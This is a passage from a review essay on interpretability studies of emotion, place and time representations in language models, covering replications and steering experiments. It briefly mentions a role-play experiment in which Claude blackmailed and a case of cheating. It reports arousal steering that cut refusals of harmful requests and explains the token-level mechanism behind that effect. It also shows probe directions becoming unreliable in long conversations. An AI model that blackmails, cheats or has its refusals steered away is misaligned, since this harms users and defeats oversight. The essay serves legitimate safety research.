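If averaged word vectors yield half of the map, and vectors for Wikipedia articles yield most of it, then Gurnee and Tegmark's probes arguably gave little reason to think that language models contain a world model rather than a large collection of correlations. Barenholtz draws roughly this conclusion, but adds that it does not show that language models lack internal models of the world.

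The other reading is that the statistics explain how models learn the concepts. Karkada and colleagues lean towards this view, and call a colour wheel learned from text "a form of perceptual grounding". That phrase claims too much, because the wheel only relates colour words to one another, but their main point is sound. How often two months appear together in text depends on the interval between them because the months follow one another in a cycle, so a method that recovers this circle has recovered something true about the year. People also learn a good deal of geography from reading, and we still count it as real knowledge.

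Knowing where a structure came from doesn't tell us whether it is a concept. GPT-2 and Mistral both have a circle of weekdays, presumably for the same statistical reason, but GPT-2 could not do the weekday problems, while edits to Mistral's circle changed its answers. The view that such structures only reflect statistics of the text therefore seems right about latitude, which Llama-3 could state but barely used to compare two places. It seems wrong about months and about the responsibility that turns sadness into guilt, because the models did more with those structures than a table of counts does. For valence, the case for a concept rests on how Claude behaves when researchers change the axis, because the axis itself is unremarkable.

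Barenholtz proposes separating the two readings for maps by testing places whose location differs from what the words around their names suggest. French Guiana would be a good test. It is in South America, next to Suriname, but it is part of France, uses the euro and sends deputies to the parliament in Paris. A map built from word associations should place its capital, Cayenne, too close to Europe. If a model placed Cayenne correctly, and its answers about distances and flight times were consistent with that position, it would be using more than word associations.

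## Do the findings hold across models, prompts and languages

Findings about emotion vectors or maps can hold up in three ways. Other models may arrange emotions or places in the same pattern. A direction computed from one set of texts may track the same property in other texts, languages and conversations. Adding that direction to the activations may also have the same effect in every setting. A finding that holds up in one of these ways may fail in another. For example, two models could both place joy opposite grief, but adding a joy vector could make one model's output cheerful and the other's incoherent.

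### The valence axis in other models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats Anthropic's work most closely. It uses the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories from the original instructions, and Hollowell kept the same 171 emotions and every other choice that Anthropic had published. The first principal component accounted for 26.7% of the variation among the vectors, about the same as in Claude. It correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. With only 45 emotions to compare, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference could easily be chance. The result shows that a model can have a valence axis without any training as an assistant.

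*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller replication using Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. The correlation with valence reached 0.76 in Apertus's best layer and 0.83 in Gemma's. Choosing the best of 30 or 40 layers inflates these figures a little, which Hollowell avoided by fixing the layer in advance.

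The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. In Apertus, the first component was almost uncorrelated with valence until about halfway through the model. In Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by Apertus, the correlation was 0.79 at layer 13 and close to zero by layer 18. Anyone who checked Gemma only two-thirds of the way through, as Anthropic did with Claude, would probably have reported that the first component did not track valence. The similarities among the emotions changed little between layers 13 and 18, so Gemma probably still distinguished pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but some other difference had become the largest.

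Two studies from April 2026 used Reddit comments from GoEmotions instead of stories written by a model. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They placed the emotions on a plane according to these distances, then rotated and scaled the plane to fit human ratings of valence and arousal. The fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

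However, Choi and Weber used only the 14% to 21% of comments whose emotion the model had named correctly. They also dropped Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B because those models got too few right. Their result therefore applies to models that were relatively good at recognizing emotions, and to the comments those models got right.

The other April study, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each of 27 emotions, the researchers subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for that emotion. They then found the combinations of principal components that best matched the valence and arousal scores the model gave to the emotion words. The match was 0.96 or 0.97 for valence and 0.79 to 0.87 for arousal, but they seem to have measured it on the same 27 emotions they had used to find the combinations,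 which makes high scores much easier to get. In a harder test on 44,728 separate English words, positions along the resulting valence and arousal axes correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal.

The April studies differ on the overall shape that the emotions form. Choi and Weber describe a V, with neutral states at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Sun and colleagues describe a circle, though a loose one, since the standard deviation of the emotions' distances from its centre is 25% to 36% of the average distance. Both shapes have pleasant emotions on one side and unpleasant ones on the other, and results from three methods and nine open models now support this separation.

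### Arousal depends on the texts

The findings on arousal have held up less well. The table gives the correlations from the studies that used stories. For Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B, it gives the best correlation across all layers.

| Model | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
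| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Changing the author of the stories affected arousal far more than changing the model that read them. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of that intensity, but they did not check this.

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the result of 0.67. Arousal appears only in the later layers, and only when the components come from all 171 emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 emotions with human ratings, the second one no longer matched arousal. The token embeddings, before any layer has run, already gave a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal. This makes sense if valence belongs largely to individual words, as the work on static embeddings suggests, while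 arousal depends more on context, such as whether a person who is shouting is furious or bored.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on sources in three models that accept both text and images. The researchers computed vectors for Ekman's six emotions from stories by three different models, two collections of photographed faces, and two sets of generated pictures. They then compared how the vectors were arranged, with 1 meaning an identical arrangement. The score was typically 0.99 between two models given the same source and 0.90 between two sources given to the same model. On a second measure, the figures were 0.95 and 0.66. Six emotions make only 15 pairs, which is a small sample, but the result is consistent with those for arousal.

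Some of the agreement between models may therefore come from their shared inputs. Claude wrote the stories for both Claude and Gemma 2 27B, so Hollowell describes the result as how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it. This is a serious worry for arousal but a minor one for valence, because comments written by people gave the same valence axis.

### Time and place in text embeddings

Researchers have found representations of locations and dates in several families of models, including Llama-2, Pythia and Llama 3. In September 2026, Feuerstein and colleagues added commercial embedding models from Voyage AI, OpenAI and Google. These models turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for search, and customers receive only that list.

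The method needs very few labelled examples. For the time axis, the researchers chose K pairs of texts from opposite ends of a period and added up the differences between their embeddings:

d = Σ (late text − early text)

The score of any other text is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and d. Kendall's τ measures how well the order of these scores matches the true order. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Random ordering would give a τ of 0 on average, and a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

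For American presidents' annual addresses to Congress from 1988 to 2019, with three pairs, τ was 0.79 for Voyage's voyage-lite-01 and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. Voyage's model also did better on Republican presidents' speeches alone (0.87 against 0.72), but OpenAI's did better on Democrats' speeches (0.80 against 0.71). With so few speeches, the ranking of the two models probably means little.

For famous places, Google's text-embedding-004 scored 0.615 on latitude and 0.795 on longitude, with each axis defined by only two pairs of places. Four labelled places are far too few to fit a latitude for every country, so this result partly avoids the country-label problem that affects the Llama-2 probes. The axes could still reflect broad regional differences in climate or culture. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because "statue"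 and "liberty" are ordinary words.

The researchers averaged the embeddings of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025. Their time axis ordered the days between their early and late examples well, but did not reliably order days outside that range. They conclude that the axis reflects how news content changed over a particular period, and is not a universal axis of time. Barenholtz's probes also gave weak results on whole periods left out of their training. In the news study, the signal survived when the researchers masked years, events and people's names, but they call those results preliminary.

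Larger models generally have better maps. The Llama-2 results showed this, and Feuerstein and colleagues cite earlier work with the same finding. Much of the advantage probably comes from storing more information about individual places.

These studies are much less informative about poorly documented regions, because both datasets favour places that people read about. Gurnee and Tegmark left out places with few Wikipedia views, and one of the embedding datasets included only towns and cities with more than 2.5 million views. The low scores for obscure buildings in New York suggest that accuracy falls when less has been written about a place. Measuring the effect by region would require adding the obscure places back and comparing places with similar amounts of text about them, such as Kenyan and Portuguese villages.

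### Old vectors on new inputs

Hollowell ran the widest test of whether emotion vectors work on new kinds of text, applying vectors from Claude's stories to 47,274 documents from other sources. In the 723 documents that scored highest, the scores of vectors that pointed in similar directions also rose and fell together from token to token, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two patterns. Much of that agreement follows from how the scores are calculated, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give nearly the same scores on any text.

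When a document contained the emotion word that names a vector, the vector's highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time, so the vectors do not merely detect their own names. But at least 52% of the vectors had their highest peaks on tokens that carry no concept, which is a reason to distrust lists of single tokens as evidence of what a vector represents.

Xing and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors transfer between text and images. In each model, the story vector and the picture vector for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. But adding a story vector while the model processed a photograph of a face changed the model's interpretation about as much as adding a vector computed from faces. The effect was fairly specific to emotion. In one model, adding emotion vectors changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the photographs and the predicted gender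 for 2%. Because a vector for anger computed from stories also works on faces, it must represent more than the vocabulary of angry stories.

For places and dates, researchers have mostly fitted a new probe for each model and often for each prompt, so it is hard to know whether one fixed direction for latitude would still work if the prompt were reworded. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, refitted their Llama-2 probes after putting ten random tokens before each name, and the probes still did worse. Results on held-out types of name and on days outside the chosen period suggest that order carries over better than exact position, and that dates carry over only within limits.

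### Other languages

The emotion replications compare models with ratings of English words, and the Reddit comments are also in English, so neither can show whether the arrangement of emotions is shared between languages or follows English usage.

Some evidence hints that models share emotion concepts across languages. Hollowell reports that Gemma's emotion vectors make words from several languages more likely. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for recognizing emotions in one language improve performance in others, without any examples in the prompt. But those vectors represent the task of labelling emotions, not individual emotions such as grief or joy. A model could represent that task the same way in English and Hindi and still represent the relationships between emotions differently in the two languages.

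*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) examines models that process speech. It describes earlier research in which emotional cues in the voice carried over only partly to new languages, and treats how far models rely on shared representations of emotion as an open question. Unlike text, speech has pitch and loudness, so a result for speech would not settle the question for text.

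A direct test would use a language that divides emotions differently from English, such as one with a single word for grief and regret. Researchers could have native speakers write stories about each emotion, compute the two vectors, and check whether they are closer together than the English ones. If they were, the model's emotion concepts would follow the usage of each language. If they were as far apart as in English, either both languages share the distinction or the model has applied the English distinction to the other language. Ratings by native speakers would help to decide which.

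### Long conversations and role-play

A direction may also change its meaning within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate true answers from false ones. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. Afterwards, the classifier scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

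The researchers suspected that they had found a direction for the expected answer rather than the true one, so they added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training to make it find something that stayed the same in both settings. The improved direction still flipped during longer conversations. In one, the researchers replayed a script as though the model had written its side, which gradually claimed spiritual powers. By the end, the direction ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, while answers to basic science questions kept roughly their original scores.

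When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The scores changed more in larger models and hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, which seems right. The direction may have tracked "true according to the current speaker" all along, which would look the same as tracking the truth until the speaker said something false.

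The experiments on the factuality direction did not test emotions, places or dates. Emotion vectors that depended on the speaker in this way would be unsurprising, because Claude's already follow whichever character is speaking. But those vectors came from stories, and the blackmail experiment had Claude play a role in a long scenario, which is the setting where the factuality direction became unreliable. Before using a "desperate" score as a warning sign, a developer would need to check it late in long conversations. A similar test for maps could have a character insist for twenty turns that Lisbon is in the Arctic. If Lisbon's latitude score rose and Oslo's did not change, the map would depend partly on the character.

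### The same push in different models

Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along the valence and arousal axes changed the tone of its answers roughly as intended, and also changed how often it refused requests. Without steering, the model refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Moderately raising arousal cut this to 59.5%, and lowering arousal by the same amount raised it to 93.5%. The effects were bigger at the highest steering strengths, but between 29% and 71% of the outputs were abnormal.

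The effect had the same direction in the two Qwen3 models as in Llama, but it took about seven times the strength to produce. At Llama's settings, the Qwen3 models would probably have shown almost no effect. Even at the higher strength, refusals in Qwen3-14B ranged only from 67.0% to 95.5%.

Steering can also work well in one direction and badly in the other. Choi and Weber steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct towards joy or anger while it wrote single sentences, and had three people rate the results from 1 to 10. Pleasantness averaged 7.29 for joy and 1.08 for anger. Steering towards anger did make the output more negative, but it mostly produced gibberish. Coherence was 8.45 for joy and 2.43 for anger, and about 40% of the recognizable words in the angry sentences were swear words.

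The effects on flattery are harder to reconcile. Adding "calm" made Claude more inclined to agree with users. In Llama, lowering arousal, which might be expected to resemble calm, reduced how often the model agreed with users' political opinions from 78% to 61%. The experiments differ in several ways, since "calm" is also pleasant and the Llama tests used multiple-choice questions. But they do not support the idea that emotional steering has one predictable effect on flattery.

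The most successful transfer was between the models that accept images. Two separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, so a vector for anger from one is meaningless in the other until it is translated. Xing and colleagues computed a translation from the two models' activations for ordinary photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 with the second model's own, and they steered it towards the right emotions. Vectors averaged over three models also steered two versions of Gemma 3 whose vectors were not in the average.

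Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested steering, so none of these studies has repeated the blackmail or cheating experiments. For time, the best example of one edit working in two models is the edit to the circle of weekdays and months in Mistral and Llama 3. Experiments on places have used different edits and questions in different models, so their mixed results are hard to compare.

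### Does steering only change which words are likely?

Sun and colleagues propose a simple explanation for the effect on refusals, which they call lexical mediation. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation with a list of weights u for that token. If a vector v is added to that activation with strength α, the token's score changes by

α (v · u)

Suppose v is (1, 0), the weights for "Here" are (0.5, 1), and the weights for "can't" are (−0.5, 1). Adding 2v raises the score for "Here" by 1 and lowers the score for "can't" by 1, which multiplies the odds of "Here" over "can't" by e², or about 7.4. A model that begins with "Here" will usually go on to help, so the vector has changed its behaviour without changing how the model represented the request.

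Llama's refusals fit this explanation, because 77.1% of them start with "I can't" and none of its helpful answers do. Tokens typical of refusals also lie slightly towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the two axes. To test the explanation, the researchers froze the scores of 21 of these tokens at their values for the first word of the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random tokens made no difference.

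This shows that refusing depends on those tokens, but not that steering works only through them. Slightly lowering arousal raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points normally, from 86.5% to 90.0%, and by 18 points with the tokens frozen, from 26.0% to 44.0%. These figures seem to contradict the researchers' claim that the steering effect collapses when the tokens are frozen. They do not refute the explanation, though, because the frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word. The researchers acknowledge that steering may also affect the model's planning or attention.

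If steering worked only by making words with a matching emotional tone more likely, it would not show that these vectors are concepts. "Sorry" is a subdued, slightly unpleasant word, and a vector that made it more likely for that reason would reflect a fact about vocabulary, not the model's use of an idea of calm or distress.

But a language model can act only by choosing words, so every successful intervention must change their probabilities. The important distinction is whether the vector does this directly or by changing how the model interprets the situation. In the preference experiment, Claude received the emotion vectors while it read about the activities, not while it chose between them, so the vectors must have affected its choices through its representation of the activities. A direct effect on word choice is also hard to reconcile with the cheating that occurred without emotional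 language. Such an effect is a plausible explanation for refusals that nearly always start the same way, but a much less plausible one for these two cases.

### Which models outsiders have examined

The largest model in the emotion replications is Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and most of the others have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. None is a current frontier model. Anthropic has applied emotion vectors to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but it developed that model itself. Anyone can pay to use commercial embedding models, but these are separate from the companies' chat models and don't give users access to the intermediate layers.

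Agreement between small models is useful evidence of what learning from text tends to produce, but weaker evidence of how a much larger model behaves, particularly since representations were less stable in the larger Gemma 3 models. Hollowell has released the code and data for the Gemma replication, so researchers with enough computing power could repeat it on the largest open models.
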